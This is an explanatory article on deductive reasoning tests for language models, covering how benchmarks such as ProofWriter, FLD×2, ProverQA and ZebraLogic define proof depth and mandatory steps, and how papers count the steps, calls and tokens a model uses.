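# Accuracy and the Number of Reasoning Steps in Deductive Tests of Language Models

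## What is a deductive reasoning test, and what counts as a step?

A deductive reasoning test gives a language model a short list of statements and requires it to judge whether another statement follows from them. (A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next; chatbots run on such models.) The answer should depend only on the list, not on anything the model learned in training. Researchers have used these tests since about 2020 to find out how long a chain of inferences a model can complete. They have repeatedly asked whether accuracy rises or falls with the number of reasoning steps, and published answers conflict, partly because "step" sometimes means an inference the problem requires and sometimes means a line of text, or a request to the model, on the way to an answer.

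Deduction means deriving a conclusion that must be true if the starting statements are true. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) contrasts deduction with induction and abduction, using a robin as an example. Given "this animal is a robin" and "all robins are birds", deduction yields "this animal is a bird". Induction infers the general rule from a robin that is a bird, and abduction uses the rule and the fact that the animal is a bird to guess that it is a robin. Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. In the abductive case, for example, the bird could be a wren.

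A deductive argument's validity depends on its form, not its content. *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the rule that if the Earth revolves around the sun, it does not have seasons. Anyone who accepts this rule and accepts that the Earth revolves around the sun must conclude that the Earth has no seasons. The inference is valid even though the rule is false. Test makers can therefore fill their problems with nonsense so that a model cannot rely on general knowledge to answer them.

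### A small problem, solved

Take these five statements:

1. Ines is a glassblower.
2. Every glassblower is a night owl.
3. Every night owl is a tea drinker.
4. Every tea drinker is a chess player.
5. Every night owl is a cyclist.

Is Ines a chess player? Each numbered statement is a premise, something the solver must accept. Premise 1 is a fact about one person and the other four are rules. The only tool the solver needs is modus ponens: from "A" and "if A then B", conclude "B". Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, write the version for general rules as follows: from f(a) and ∀x(f(x) → g(x)), conclude g(a). Here a is an individual, f and g are properties, and ∀x means "for every x". The solution takes three lines:

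- Premises 1 and 2 give: Ines is a night owl.
- That conclusion and premise 3 give: Ines is a tea drinker.
- That conclusion and premise 4 give: Ines is a chess player.

Each line is one rule application, which derives one new statement from earlier ones. The proof has three rule applications, so its size is 3. Each one after the first uses the result of the one before it, so the proof's depth, the number of layers between the premises and the conclusion, is also 3.

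Premise 5 is a distractor, a premise the proof doesn't use. It is a fairly good one because a solver who knows that Ines is a night owl can validly infer "Ines is a cyclist", which doesn't help with the proof. Saparov and He call such a step misleading, as opposed to invalid.

A proof's size and depth differ when the proof branches. If we add the rule "everyone who is both a chess player and a cyclist is a prizewinner" and ask whether Ines is a prizewinner, premise 5 becomes part of the proof. The proof then needs five rule applications but only four layers, because the inference about cycling is on a separate branch from the main chain.

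Even for the original question, the count of three steps depends on what the solver may do in a single step. Saparov and He note that their modus ponens combines two steps of natural deduction, a standard system of logical rules. The first turns "every glassblower is a night owl" into "if Ines is a glassblower, Ines is a night owl", and the second applies that sentence to Ines. Counted this way, the proof has six steps. A solver might also chain the rules first, getting "every glassblower is a tea drinker", then "every glassblower is a chess player", and apply only the last of these to Ines. This also takes three steps, but the solver never establishes that Ines is a night owl or drinks tea. Yu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *P-FOLIO*, asked trained annotators to write proofs using a fixed list of inference rules, and found in a pilot that different annotators sometimes proved the same conclusion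 differently. A researcher therefore has to specify the permitted rules before calling a step mandatory, meaning that it occurs in every proof.

### True, false and unknown

The premises prove that Ines is a chess player, so "Ines is a chess player" is true and "Ines is not a chess player" is false. "Ines is a swimmer" is harder to label because the premises contain nothing about swimming.

Under the open-world assumption, a statement that the premises neither prove nor disprove is unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, any statement the solver cannot prove counts as false, so if it cannot prove that Ines swims, then she does not swim. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) provides one version of its problems for each assumption.

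The choice between a closed and an open world can change the proofs as well as the labels. Belcak, Lanzendörfer and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Examining the Emergence of Deductive Reasoning in Generative Language Models*, give a closed-world problem in which Fiona is green, no premise settles whether she is round, and anything green and not round is white. In a closed world Fiona is not round, so the rule applies and "Fiona is white" is true after one rule application. In an open world the solver cannot conclude that Fiona is not round, so the rule never applies and "Fiona is white" is unknown.

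Steps are also hard to count for unknown statements, because they have no proof and so no proof depth. A solver looking for "Ines is a chess player" can stop after three inferences, but to confirm that the statement about swimming is unknown, it has to derive everything it can (night owl, tea drinker, chess player, cyclist) and check that swimming isn't there. For every question, one of the systems that Tafjord and colleagues built generates one-step conclusions until none are left and only then looks for the statement in question, so it would make four inferences about Ines whatever the label.

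The number of possible labels also affects how to interpret a score. Blind guessing gets half the answers right on a test with equal numbers of true and false answers, and a third right on a test with three balanced labels. An answer accuracy (the share of final labels that are right) of 55% is therefore barely above chance on the two-label test but clearly above it on the three-label test.

### The test sets that recur

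Most of the evidence comes from a few test sets. ProofWriter, by Tafjord and colleagues, consists of simple facts and rules in templated English ("Charlie is blue", "Kind people are young"). Software generated these from small logic programs, and each provable question comes with all its possible proofs, more than 3,000 for some of the deepest questions. PrOntoQA, by Saparov and He, is narrower. Its problems require only repeated modus ponens along a single chain of categories, usually invented ones such as "wumpus".

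Morishita and colleagues thought these if-then rules were too limited. Their dataset, FLD (Formal Logic Deduction), contains proofs built from the basic rules of first-order logic (the logic of "all", "some", "and", "or", "not" and "if") and filled with random content. It also contains distractors that resemble the needed premises in form. To make an "unknown" problem, the generator drops some of the facts the proof needs.

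Human writers wrote the problems in *FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which has 1,430 conclusions over 487 sets of premises, in natural prose and mostly in line with real-world facts. One problem lists six types of wild turkey and rules out five of them for a turkey named Tom, so the solver must conclude by elimination that Tom belongs to the sixth. ProverQA, introduced in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), was designed to combine natural wording with automatic production. A language model wrote the background stories and sentences, while a theorem prover, Prover9, worked out the logic. Some of the distractors in ProverQA's 1,500 problems are about someone else, while others connect to the real chain of reasoning but lead only to an uncertain result.

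In the remaining two sets, the solver has to work out an arrangement. LogicalDeduction, part of the BIG-bench collection of language model tests, gives clues about the order of a few objects, such as books on a shelf. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used its full test set of 300 problems. ZebraLogic (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 logic grid puzzles in which the solver works out who lives in which house, what each person drinks and so on. A puzzle counts as solved only if every cell is right. A grid with N houses and M attributes can be filled in (N!)^M ways, which is 4 for the smallest puzzles and about 10^17 for the largest, so guessing is very unlikely to work on any but the smallest.

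| Test set | Form of the answer | Published measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | True/False, or True/False/Unknown | Proof depth, 0 to 5 |
| PrOntoQA | True/False | 1, 3 or 5 "hops" along the chain |
| FLD | Proved/Disproved/Unknown | Depth of the proof tree, any value the user sets |
| FOLIO | True/False/Unknown | Reasoning depth, 0 to 7 |
| ProverQA | True/False/Uncertain | 1–2, 3–5 or 6–9 steps |
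| LogicalDeduction | Multiple choice | No step count |
| ZebraLogic | A completed grid | Grid size, and how often a standard solver has to backtrack |

A depth of 0 in ProofWriter means the answer is already among the stated facts. When a program generates the problems, the published number of steps is usually the planted depth, which is the program's target proof length.

### Steps a problem requires and steps a model uses

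The table's last column describes the problems, not what a model does with them. Early language models typically answered such questions immediately, with only a label. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few worked examples before the question, and large models then wrote out their own intermediate reasoning before answering, with clear gains on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. They named this written reasoning a chain of thought. For Ines, it would be the three lines given earlier, followed by "True".

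Developers train reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before answering, without any examples in the prompt. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, these models generate reasoning tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) in addition to the visible answer, and OpenAI charges for them as output even though developers cannot read them. Another OpenAI guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, adds that users see only a summary of the reasoning. This text is commonly called thinking tokens.

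A model may therefore do almost no work or a great deal on a problem that requires three rule applications. Belcak and colleagues allowed no written steps, making models answer with a single token at proof depths from 0 to 3. In Saparov and He's longest problems about made-up categories, 2.4% of the model's written steps skipped an intermediate conclusion, although every example in the prompt spelled each one out. A reasoning model, by contrast, might use several hundred tokens on the Ines problem, trying the cycling rule, dropping it, and checking the whole chain again. A step count means little without a unit, which may be model calls, written steps or tokens.

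The complexity of a problem and the amount of reasoning a model writes tend to increase together, which causes a good deal of confusion. Lin and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 models wrote more hidden reasoning as puzzles became more complex, so a long response is partly a sign of a hard problem.

### Three comparisons behind "more steps, more accuracy"

A claim that accuracy rises or falls with the number of steps can be based on a comparison across problems, methods or lengths. These comparisons can give very different results. Suppose, hypothetically, that models P and Q each attempt 100 short problems, which require three rule applications, and 100 long ones, which require nine.

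| | Short problems | Long problems |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 90 right, 200 tokens on average | 50 right, 400 tokens on average |
| Model Q | 98 right, 1,000 tokens on average | 80 right, 3,000 tokens on average |

A comparison across problems keeps the model fixed and makes the problems harder. Q uses three times as many tokens on the long problems and its accuracy drops from 98% to 80%, so more steps go with lower accuracy. The extra tokens don't necessarily cause the drop, because the long problems are harder and also lead to longer responses. ZebraLogic provides a real example, using models from 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best non-reasoning model, solved 36.2% of all the puzzles but only 4.0% of the large ones and 1.0% of the very largest.

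A comparison across methods keeps the problems fixed and changes the solver. On the long problems, Q writes 7.5 times as much as P and gets 80 right against 50, so more steps go with more accuracy here. The ZebraLogic results show the same pattern: o1 wrote nearly ten times as many hidden tokens as other models and solved 81.0% of the puzzles. The gap can't be attributed to length alone, because the models differ in training. Lin and colleagues also ran o1 three times and kept the best result, because they could not fix its output as they did for the others.

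The method in which the model reasons at greater length is not always more accurate. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the same 600 ProofWriter problems in three ways. It got 52.67% right when it answered directly, 68.11% with a chain of thought, and 79.66% when it only translated the problem into formal notation and left the inferences to a logic program. On PrOntoQA, the chain of thought was more accurate than the logic program, 98.79% to 83.20%.

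A careless summary of the 400 invented answers can make longer answers look either more or less accurate, depending on how the answers are grouped. Model P averages 300 tokens and 70% accuracy, while model Q averages 2,000 tokens and 89%, so grouping by model makes longer answers look more accurate. Grouping by problem type reverses the pattern, because the short problems average 600 tokens and 94% accuracy and the long ones 1,700 tokens and 65%.

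One way to compare response lengths is to keep the model and the problem fixed. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a researcher can give Q the same long problem 100 times and get 100 different responses. Suppose the 50 shorter responses average 2,000 tokens and 45 are right, while the 50 longer ones average 4,000 tokens and 35 are right. The longer responses are less accurate here, perhaps because Q writes more when its reasoning has gone wrong.

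But suppose the researcher instead imposes a step limit, stopping every run on that problem at 1,000 tokens and demanding an answer, and Q gets 40 out of 100. The limit has halved Q's accuracy, even though Q was most accurate on the runs it ended early by itself. A study that sorts a model's own runs by length and one that sets the length from outside could therefore report opposite findings about the same model on the same problem without either being mistaken.

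## How many steps does a problem require?

A planted depth describes only the proof from which a program built the problem. The same conclusion may have other proofs, some shorter, and a solver can use any of them, so the number of steps a problem requires depends on all its proofs.

### Planting a proof

A generator that sets the difficulty in advance builds the proof first and then the problem around it. For FLD, Morishita and colleagues wrote a program that picks an inference rule at random and treats it as a small tree, with the rule's conclusion at the root and its premises as leaves. The program then finds another rule that has this conclusion among its premises and attaches it at the root, which adds a layer. It repeats this until the tree reaches the requested depth, and adds side branches by attaching rules whose conclusions match the leaves. The leaves become the problem's premises,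 the root becomes the statement to judge, and the requested depth becomes the difficulty label.

Qi and colleagues' program builds ProverQA problems backward from the goal. Given a goal such as "f₃ is true", it samples a rule that leads to it, such as "if f₁ and f₂, then f₃". The theorem prover determines which truth values f₁ and f₂ must have. The program then samples rules for f₁ and f₂, and stops when it has the desired number of steps.

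ProofWriter instead measures depth after generating a problem. It reuses the design of an earlier test set, RuleTaker, from Clark, Tafjord and Richardson's *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020). Their program writes 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules at random, derives everything that follows from them, and then picks questions. A provable statement's label is the depth of its shallowest proof. Clark and colleagues also gave unprovable statements a depth, based on how far a search for a proof gets before it fails. Tafjord and colleagues later reported unprovable questions as a separate group with no depth.

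### How shorter proofs get in

A planted five-step proof shows that five steps are enough, but a shorter proof may exist, and the generator does not normally check for one. A distractor can create a shorter proof by accident. Suppose a generator plants a three-step proof that Ines is a chess player, using the premises that Ines is a glassblower, every glassblower is a night owl, every night owl is a tea drinker, and every tea drinker is a chess player. If it then adds the distractor "every night owl is a chess player", a solver can finish in two steps, but the problem is still labeled as needing three.

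Human proofs can be too long as well. Yu and colleagues recorded only one proof for each problem because a proof of six steps or more took an annotator about an hour to write. Their example problem has these premises: no mansion house is in an urban area, all skyscrapers are in urban areas, every creepy haunted house is a mansion house, every terrifying Halloween building is a creepy haunted house, and the LaLaurie House is either a creepy haunted house or a terrifying Halloween building. The annotator had to refute the claim that if the LaLaurie House is either a skyscraper or a creepy haunted house, then it is not a mansion house.

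The annotator's proof, which Yu and colleagues count as 14 steps, begins with general statements such as "a creepy haunted house is not a skyscraper" and turns to the LaLaurie House only later. Starting with the house takes seven steps under the same rules:

1. It is a creepy haunted house or a creepy haunted house (replacing "terrifying Halloween building" by what it implies).
2. It is a creepy haunted house.
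3. It is a mansion house.
4. It is not in an urban area.
5. It is not a skyscraper.
6. It is a creepy haunted house and not a skyscraper.
7. It is all that and a mansion house.

Theorem provers, which search for proofs automatically, do not reliably find short ones. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) show that a goal the prover Vampire proved by contradiction has a direct proof of only eight steps. They define reasoning depth as the length of a proof's longest branch and warn that their published distribution of depths applies only to the problems whose proofs came from Vampire.

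Some tests deliberately use problems with several proofs. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vault that Emma can enter with a PIN, a fingerprint or a security escort. The escort route uses two premises, and the other two use three each. The LogicGraph generator builds a chain of reasoning, picks an intermediate conclusion on it, and builds another way of reaching that conclusion. The resulting problems have between 2 and 19 valid routes, so a single step count can't describe the work each one requires.

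### Shortest depth, smallest proof and mandatory steps

*Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) replaces the single label with several measures, three of which matter most here. The shortest depth is the smallest number of layers in any proof of the conclusion. The smallest proof size is the fewest rule applications in any proof. The number of mandatory steps is how many steps appear in every proof.

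A rule application here means a particular rule applied to particular premises to reach a particular conclusion, so two inferences that reach the same conclusion from different premises are different steps. To test whether a step is mandatory, a program forbids only that rule application and checks whether the solver can still reach the goal. The program only has to test the steps of one proof, because a mandatory step occurs in every proof. For the same reason, the number of mandatory steps can't exceed the number of steps in the smallest proof.

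A proof is minimal if removing any of its steps breaks it. This definition is useful for counting steps because it excludes proofs with unnecessary ones.

### One chain under two sets of rules

Suppose the premises are a, a → b, b → c, c → d, d → e and e → f, where the arrow means "if … then", and the goal is f. If modus ponens is the only rule, the solver has to derive b, c, d, e and f in that order, because each can be derived only from the letter before it. The shortest depth, the size of the smallest proof and the number of mandatory steps are therefore all five.

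Now allow the solver to chain implications as well. The rule for this, hypothetical syllogism, takes "if A then B" and "if B then C" and concludes "if A then C". On a chain with two rules (a, a → b and b → c, with goal c) the solver now has two minimal proofs:

- Derive b from a and a → b, then derive c from b and b → c.
- Derive a → c from the two rules, then derive c from a and a → c.

Both proofs have two steps and end with c, but one derives c from b and the other derives it from a → c. They have no step in common, so the problem has no step that every solver must take.

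With three rules (adding c → d, with goal d) there are five minimal proofs. Listed by what the solver derives at each step, they are:

1. b, then c, then d
2. b, then b → d, then d
3. a → c, then c, then d
4. a → c, then a → d, then d
5. b → d, then a → d, then d

Proofs 1 and 5 have no step in common, which is enough to show that nothing is mandatory.

The same reasoning gives the count for any length. Each step replaces two neighbouring statements with one, so reducing the six statements of the five-rule chain to f always takes five steps, in any order. The number of proofs follows from the last step, which combines a result from the left part of the chain with a result from the right part. The left part can contain one to five of the six statements, and the right part contains the rest. A part with one, two, three, four or five statements can be reduced in 1, 1, 2, 5 or 14 ways, respectively.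 Multiplying the ways for the left and right parts and adding the products gives 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14 = 42, the number Juran and colleagues report.

| Rules in the chain | Steps in each minimal proof | Shortest depth | Minimal proofs | Mandatory steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 14 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 42 | 0 |

The shortest depth falls because the solver can work on separate parts of the chain at the same time. In the five-rule chain, it can derive b, b → d and d → f in the first layer, d in the second and f in the third. This one problem therefore has a planted depth of 5, a smallest proof of five steps, a shortest depth of 3 and no mandatory steps.

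The number of mandatory steps, in the last column, shows how much of the route is fixed, not how long it must be, which is given by the size of the smallest proof. The five-rule chain has no mandatory step, yet every proof of it takes five steps and uses all six premises. Juran and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a problem has two ten-step proofs that share nothing. It has no mandatory step, but every solution takes at least ten steps.

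### Why every count depends on the rules

Other rules change the counts in the same way. Wu and colleagues use seven basic argument forms and show how to derive a rule outside the list, destructive dilemma. This rule lets a solver infer "either not p or not r" from "if p then q", "if r then s" and "either not q or not s". A solver that has the rule needs one step, while a solver with only the seven basic forms needs three. It must reverse the first implication into "if not q then not p", reverse the second in the same way, and combine the results.

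Logic alone doesn't determine the natural size of a reasoning step. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2024) points to Gödel's 1930 completeness theorem, which guarantees that a small set of basic rules, the axioms, can reproduce any valid inference in first-order logic as a series of steps. A designer can therefore choose very small steps and get long proofs. A designer can also choose a larger step, such as the valid rule "From a, a → b, b → c, c → d, d → e and e → f, conclude f", which solves the five-rule chain in one step.

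However, adding rules affects the counts in a predictable direction. Every proof under the original rules is still a proof under the larger set, and there may be new ones. An avoidable step therefore stays avoidable, while a mandatory step may become avoidable because a new proof may not use it. The shortest depth and the size of the smallest proof can only fall or stay the same.

A step that Juran and colleagues find avoidable remains avoidable for any solver with additional valid rules, but a step they find mandatory might be avoidable with a rule they did not include. To measure the effect, they added rules that combine two steps into one. The average number of mandatory steps fell from 11.1 to 8.7, but the ranking of problems by that number changed little (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 means an identical order). Comparisons between problems are therefore more reliable than the absolute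 numbers.

### What the test sets require

Juran and colleagues audited eight datasets this way. For each, they translated the underlying formulas into a logic with a stated list of rules and checked the translation. All 11,376 ProofWriter questions with a True or False answer came out with the right label, as did all 455 problems they drew from FLD×2, the larger successor to FLD released by Morishita and colleagues in 2024. FLD×2 has about 50 inference rules, compared with 13 in FLD, and its problems contain up to 20 distractors.

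| Sample | Published depth | Shortest depth | Smallest proof | Mandatory steps | Problems with no mandatory step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 5 (300 problems) | 5 | 5.00 | 5.05 | 4.74 | 0.7% |
| FLD×2, depth 5 (400 problems) | 5 | 2.38 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 18% |
| ZebraLogic (400 cells) | none | 2.79 | at most 3.48 | 0.84 | 71% |

The numbers in the middle columns are averages. ProofWriter's label is the shortest depth, so the two had to match. The informative figure is 4.74 mandatory steps out of about five. Some of ProofWriter's deepest questions have thousands of proofs, but those proofs can differ at one point and agree everywhere else. The figure depends on what counts as a step, and for ProofWriter the audit counts only applying an if-then rule to facts. If a solver may also chain implications, a run of simple rules behaves like the chain from a to f, and fewer of its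 steps are mandatory.

Three things account for the gap between 5 planted steps and 2.08 mandatory steps in FLD×2. FLD×2 counts applying a general statement to a particular case as a step, and the audit does not, which reduces the 5 to 4.35. Many problems also have a proof shorter than the planted one, which reduces the average to 3.08. Alternative proofs of the same length or longer account for the remaining step. The gap grows with planted depth, since problems of depth 1 have 0.84 mandatory steps on average and problems of depth 3 have 1.20, so each extra unit of depth adds much less than one mandatory step. The alternative proofs come from different ways of combining the planted premises, not from the distractors, because the planted premises are always the only minimal set that settles the question.

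FLD×2's own generator treats chaining as a single step, so allowing it in the audit is fair. When Juran and colleagues repeated the count with FLD×2's basic rules and three of its derived ones, 41% of problems across all depths had no mandatory step, compared with 40% under the audit's rules. Adding contraposition, the rule that reverses "if p then q" into "if not q then not p", lowered the depth-5 average from 2.08 to 1.37. A more serious limitation is that the audit's rules don't allow a solver to assume something provisionally and see what follows, and they cannot derive some statements about existence. As a result, 35% of the depth-5 problems are missing from the average, and these may well have more mandatory steps.

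For ZebraLogic, Juran and colleagues looked at the single cells of a puzzle grid that a solver can fill by propagation, which means crossing out the values that the clues exclude, without guessing. Of these cells, 71% have no mandatory step. That 71% consists of 33% where the same clues lead to the answer by different routes of two or more steps, 6% where different sets of clues are each sufficient, and about 32% that really are easy, because the puzzle gives them away or a solver can fill them in one step in more than one way. Each clue is still necessary for the full solution, so the finding weakens accuracy per cell as a measure of reasoning much more than it weakens ZebraLogic's own score, the share of whole puzzles solved.

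For ProverQA, Juran and colleagues used a logic solver to search for the smallest sets of premises that settle each question. This method doesn't count steps, so its results don't depend on a choice of inference rules. The premises cited in ProverQA's reasoning chains always suffice, but fewer would do in 8% of the easy problems, 30% of the medium ones and 54% of the hard ones. The published length is therefore least reliable for the hard problems, which are labelled 6 to 9 steps. Qi and colleagues also designed the hard problems to require reasoning against the direction of a rule, from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p", whereas the easy and medium problems mostly require forward reasoning.

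FOLIO has much less redundancy by the same test. In a corrected version of the dataset, a label depends on 4.1 of 6.6 premises on average, and 93% of problems have only one minimal set of premises. LogicGraph's problems have the multiple routes that Wu and colleagues built into them. In the group with eight or more routes, no problem has a premise that every route uses.

### Problems in which every planted step is mandatory

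Repairing a test by planting proofs as before and keeping only the problems that pass the audit works well only for short proofs. When Juran and colleagues planted proofs of eight rule applications in propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", without "all" or "some"), 52% of the problems needed every planted step. With 30 rule applications, only 5% did. They therefore built the proofs backwards from the goal and kept a list of patterns that can always be bypassed. If chaining is allowed, one such pattern is a modus ponens whose fact comes from another modus ponens, as in the chain from a to f. The program avoids these patterns and still audits each finished problem. In 99% to 100% of attempts, this produced a problem that required every planted step, even at 60 steps.

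One of their problems has these premises:

- Either Nora is happy or Kenji is calm.
- Jonas studies law.
- If Tara drinks tea, then Grace is busy.
- Grace is not busy.
- If Jonas studies law, then, if Tara does not drink tea, Nora is not happy and Bob is tired.

The goal is to prove that Kenji is calm. Since Grace is not busy, Tara does not drink tea. Since Jonas studies law, the last premise reduces to "if Tara does not drink tea, Nora is not happy and Bob is tired". Together, these two results give "Nora is not happy and Bob is tired". The solver takes "Nora is not happy" from this and concludes that Kenji is calm. This five-step proof is the only minimal one, and all five steps are mandatory even though the solver is allowed to chain implications. Juran and colleagues also gave language models problems built this way to see whether errors increase with the number of mandatory steps.

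The result still depends on the rules. The rule list for this problem does not include contraposition. A solver that has it can turn the third premise into "if Grace is not busy, then Tara does not drink tea", chain that with the reduced form of the last premise, and get "if Grace is not busy, then Nora is not happy and Bob is tired". That solver never has to establish that Tara does not drink tea. Its proof is one step longer, but it can avoid two of the five steps that are mandatory without contraposition.

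## How are the steps a model uses counted?

A program can work out a problem's shortest depth or its mandatory steps without running a language model. The steps a model uses have to be counted from its output, which is ordinary text with no fixed boundary between one inference and the next. Researchers therefore choose a unit to count, and on the same problem one unit can give a count ten times as large as another.

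### One problem in several units

*LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) shows a model failing a ProofWriter problem. The model has to judge whether the cat eats the bald eagle. The premises include that the bald eagle chases the cat, that if anything chases the cat then the cat chases the dog, and that whatever chases the dog eats the bald eagle. Two rule applications prove that the cat does eat the bald eagle. The model wrote four numbered lines. In line 1 it correctly derives that the cat chases the dog, in lines 2 and 3 it claims that nothing further follows from the premises, and in line 4 it gives the wrong answer, "unknown".

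This attempt took one call to the model and contains four numbered steps, six sentences, about 80 words (somewhat more in tokens) and one rule application.

Sentences are easy to count because a program only has to find where they end, but the count depends on writing style. Line 1 uses three sentences for a single inference, one each for the fact, the rule and the conclusion. A terser model would put all three in one sentence.

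A count of numbered steps depends on how the model divides up its reasoning. He and Roy numbered the steps in the prompt's worked examples so that the model would number its own. They define a step in a chain of thought as a choice of premises plus an inference from them. The failed attempt has four numbered lines, but only line 1 fits that definition.

When a method runs in rounds, the rounds can also be counted. DetermLR (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is a program that repeatedly has a model choose promising premises, combine them into a new statement and check the result. The paper prints a successful attempt at the same problem that took seven rounds. In round 1 the model derives that the cat chases the dog, and in round 7 that it eats the bald eagle, but rounds 3 and 4 only restate the fact that the bald eagle chases the cat. The number of rounds shows how long the procedure ran, but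 not how many rounds made progress or how much work went into each.

Formal proofs have clear boundaries between steps. In a proof assistant such as Lean, which is a program that checks proofs, a step is usually a tactic, a command that changes what remains to be proved. But the number of lines is a poor measure of the number of inferences, because a single line of Lean can nest all three rule applications of the Ines problem. A finished proof also leaves out the search for it. An, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learn from Failure* that a model proving theorems this way has to try various tactics at each point, and that most published proofs contain only the ones that worked.

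### Counting calls

A program that calls a model many times can count its calls exactly. LogicTree, He and Roy's method, calls the model for four tasks: picking the rules that might apply to a known fact, trying to derive a new statement from a rule, looking for a missing fact when a rule has several conditions, and comparing each statement with the question.

Following their algorithm by hand on the question of whether Ines is a chess player, and assuming that every call returns the right result, gives 12 calls:

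- one to compare the given fact with the question
- three to pick rules
- four to derive that Ines is a night owl, a tea drinker, a cyclist and a chess player
- four to compare these statements with the question

The program makes a thirteenth call if it looks for rules about cyclists before rules about tea drinkers. The proof still has three rule applications, and a chain of thought could give all of them in one call.

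Counting calls treats a call that returns one short sentence the same as one that returns thousands of tokens. It also leaves out work done outside the model. LogicTree uses spaCy, a language-processing library, to decide which facts and rules to try first, and this adds no calls. In Zhang, Yang and colleagues' *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), one role proposes statements, another verifies them and a third decides when to stop and answer. The verifier can be another copy of the model or an external tool such as a theorem prover. Using a tool as the verifier instead of the model would reduce the number of calls, even though the method would check just as many statements.

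### The rules in LogicTree and DetermLR

He and Roy set out their counting rules in an appendix (Appendix E), and the rules differ between methods.

| Method | How it works | What counts as a step |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The model reasons in one response | Each numbered step |
| Selection-Inference | One call picks premises, the next infers from them | Each call, so two per round, for at most 10 rounds |
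| Cumulative Reasoning | Calls propose and verify statements | Each call, plus each numbered step in a final chain of thought |
| Tree of Thoughts | Calls explore several branches of reasoning | Each call, with a step limit of 80 |
| LAMBADA | Calls work backward from the question | Each call, with a step limit of 80 |
| LogicTree | Calls work forward from the facts | Each call, with a step limit of 80 |

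Choosing premises and drawing an inference from them counts as one step in a chain of thought but two in Selection-Inference. In LogicTree it usually counts as three, because a further call compares the result with the question. He and Roy report that, across five datasets, a chain of thought averaged 3.5 steps with GPT-4o-mini, 4.4 with GPT-4o and 4.9 with Llama 3.3 70B, while LogicTree averaged 17.6, 20.3 and 19.7. LogicTree does more work, but part of the gap arises because the two methods count steps differently.

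Comparing step counts also requires caution when the methods call the model many times. With GPT-4o, LogicTree averaged 20.3 steps and Tree of Thoughts 15.7. He and Roy explain that one call in Tree of Thoughts can derive several statements, while one in LogicTree can derive at most one.

To test their spaCy ranking, they replaced it with model calls that ranked the facts and rules, but did not count those calls as steps. This version averaged 30.6 steps on ProofWriter, against 23.5 with spaCy. Counting the ranking calls would widen the gap, so the omission doesn't weaken the case for spaCy, but the version without spaCy made more than 30.6 calls on average.

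Sun and colleagues count a whole chain of thought as 1 step, however long it is. They count self-consistency, which samples several chains and takes the majority answer, as 16 steps when it samples 16 chains. He and Roy found that GPT-4o's chains on ProofWriter averaged 4.3 steps, so 16 chains of that length would count as about 69 steps under their rule.

The first version of the DetermLR paper, *From Indeterminacy to Determinacy* (2023), lists the same numbers under the heading "visited states". That term suits search puzzles such as the Game of 24, for which Zhang and colleagues use it. In that game, the player combines four numbers to make 24, and each combination leaves a definite new set of numbers. It is less clear what counts as a state when a model writes several inferences in one response.

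Both teams tested their methods on 600 ProofWriter problems from the depth-5 group, under the open-world assumption. These are their average step counts:

| Method | DetermLR paper, GPT-4 | LogicTree paper, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 1 | 4.3 |
| 16 sampled chains | 16 | not tested |
| Selection-Inference | 17.46 | 19.4 |
| Cumulative Reasoning | 16.76 | 25.7 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 24.57 | 20.2 |
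| LAMBADA | 15.04 | 19.6 |
| The team's own method | 14.63 | 23.5 |

Tree of Thoughts takes the most steps in one column and Cumulative Reasoning in the other. The models and settings differ as well as the counting rules, so the table can't show how much of the disagreement comes from counting. Because of these differences, step averages from different papers shouldn't be compared directly.

### Does DetermLR count its scoring and checking calls?

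DetermLR has the model score the premises, combine the chosen ones and check each new statement for validity, usefulness and repetition. Sun and colleagues print separate prompts for scoring, combining and checking validity, but do not say which of these calls count as steps. The README for their code lists a usefulness check that users can switch off and a final vote among 4, 8 or 16 answers, but it includes no rule for counting steps either.

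The published averages suggest that the count leaves some calls out. On four of the test sets, DetermLR took between 1.83 and 2.63 steps for each new statement it generated. If scoring, combining and checking each take at least one call, every statement that passes needs at least three calls. A final vote among 16 answers would also by itself exceed DetermLR's average total of 8.57 steps on FOLIO. A step in DetermLR is therefore probably closer to one attempt at a new statement than to one call.

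This doesn't necessarily make the comparison with Cumulative Reasoning unfair, because that method also makes verification calls. Running time is a rough check on the step counts, since it includes every call, counted or not. On ProofWriter, DetermLR took 13% fewer steps than Cumulative Reasoning. On a separate sample of 600 ProofWriter problems, it took 72.2 seconds per problem, 11% less than Cumulative Reasoning's 81.5. The two reductions are similar, although running time also depends on the hardware and on how busy the provider's servers are.

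### When steps and tokens disagree

A token count is the most complete measure of what a model writes because it includes every false start and repetition, but this also means it doesn't show whether the text made progress. Models also split text into tokens differently, so 1,000 tokens from one model may contain more words than 1,000 from another.

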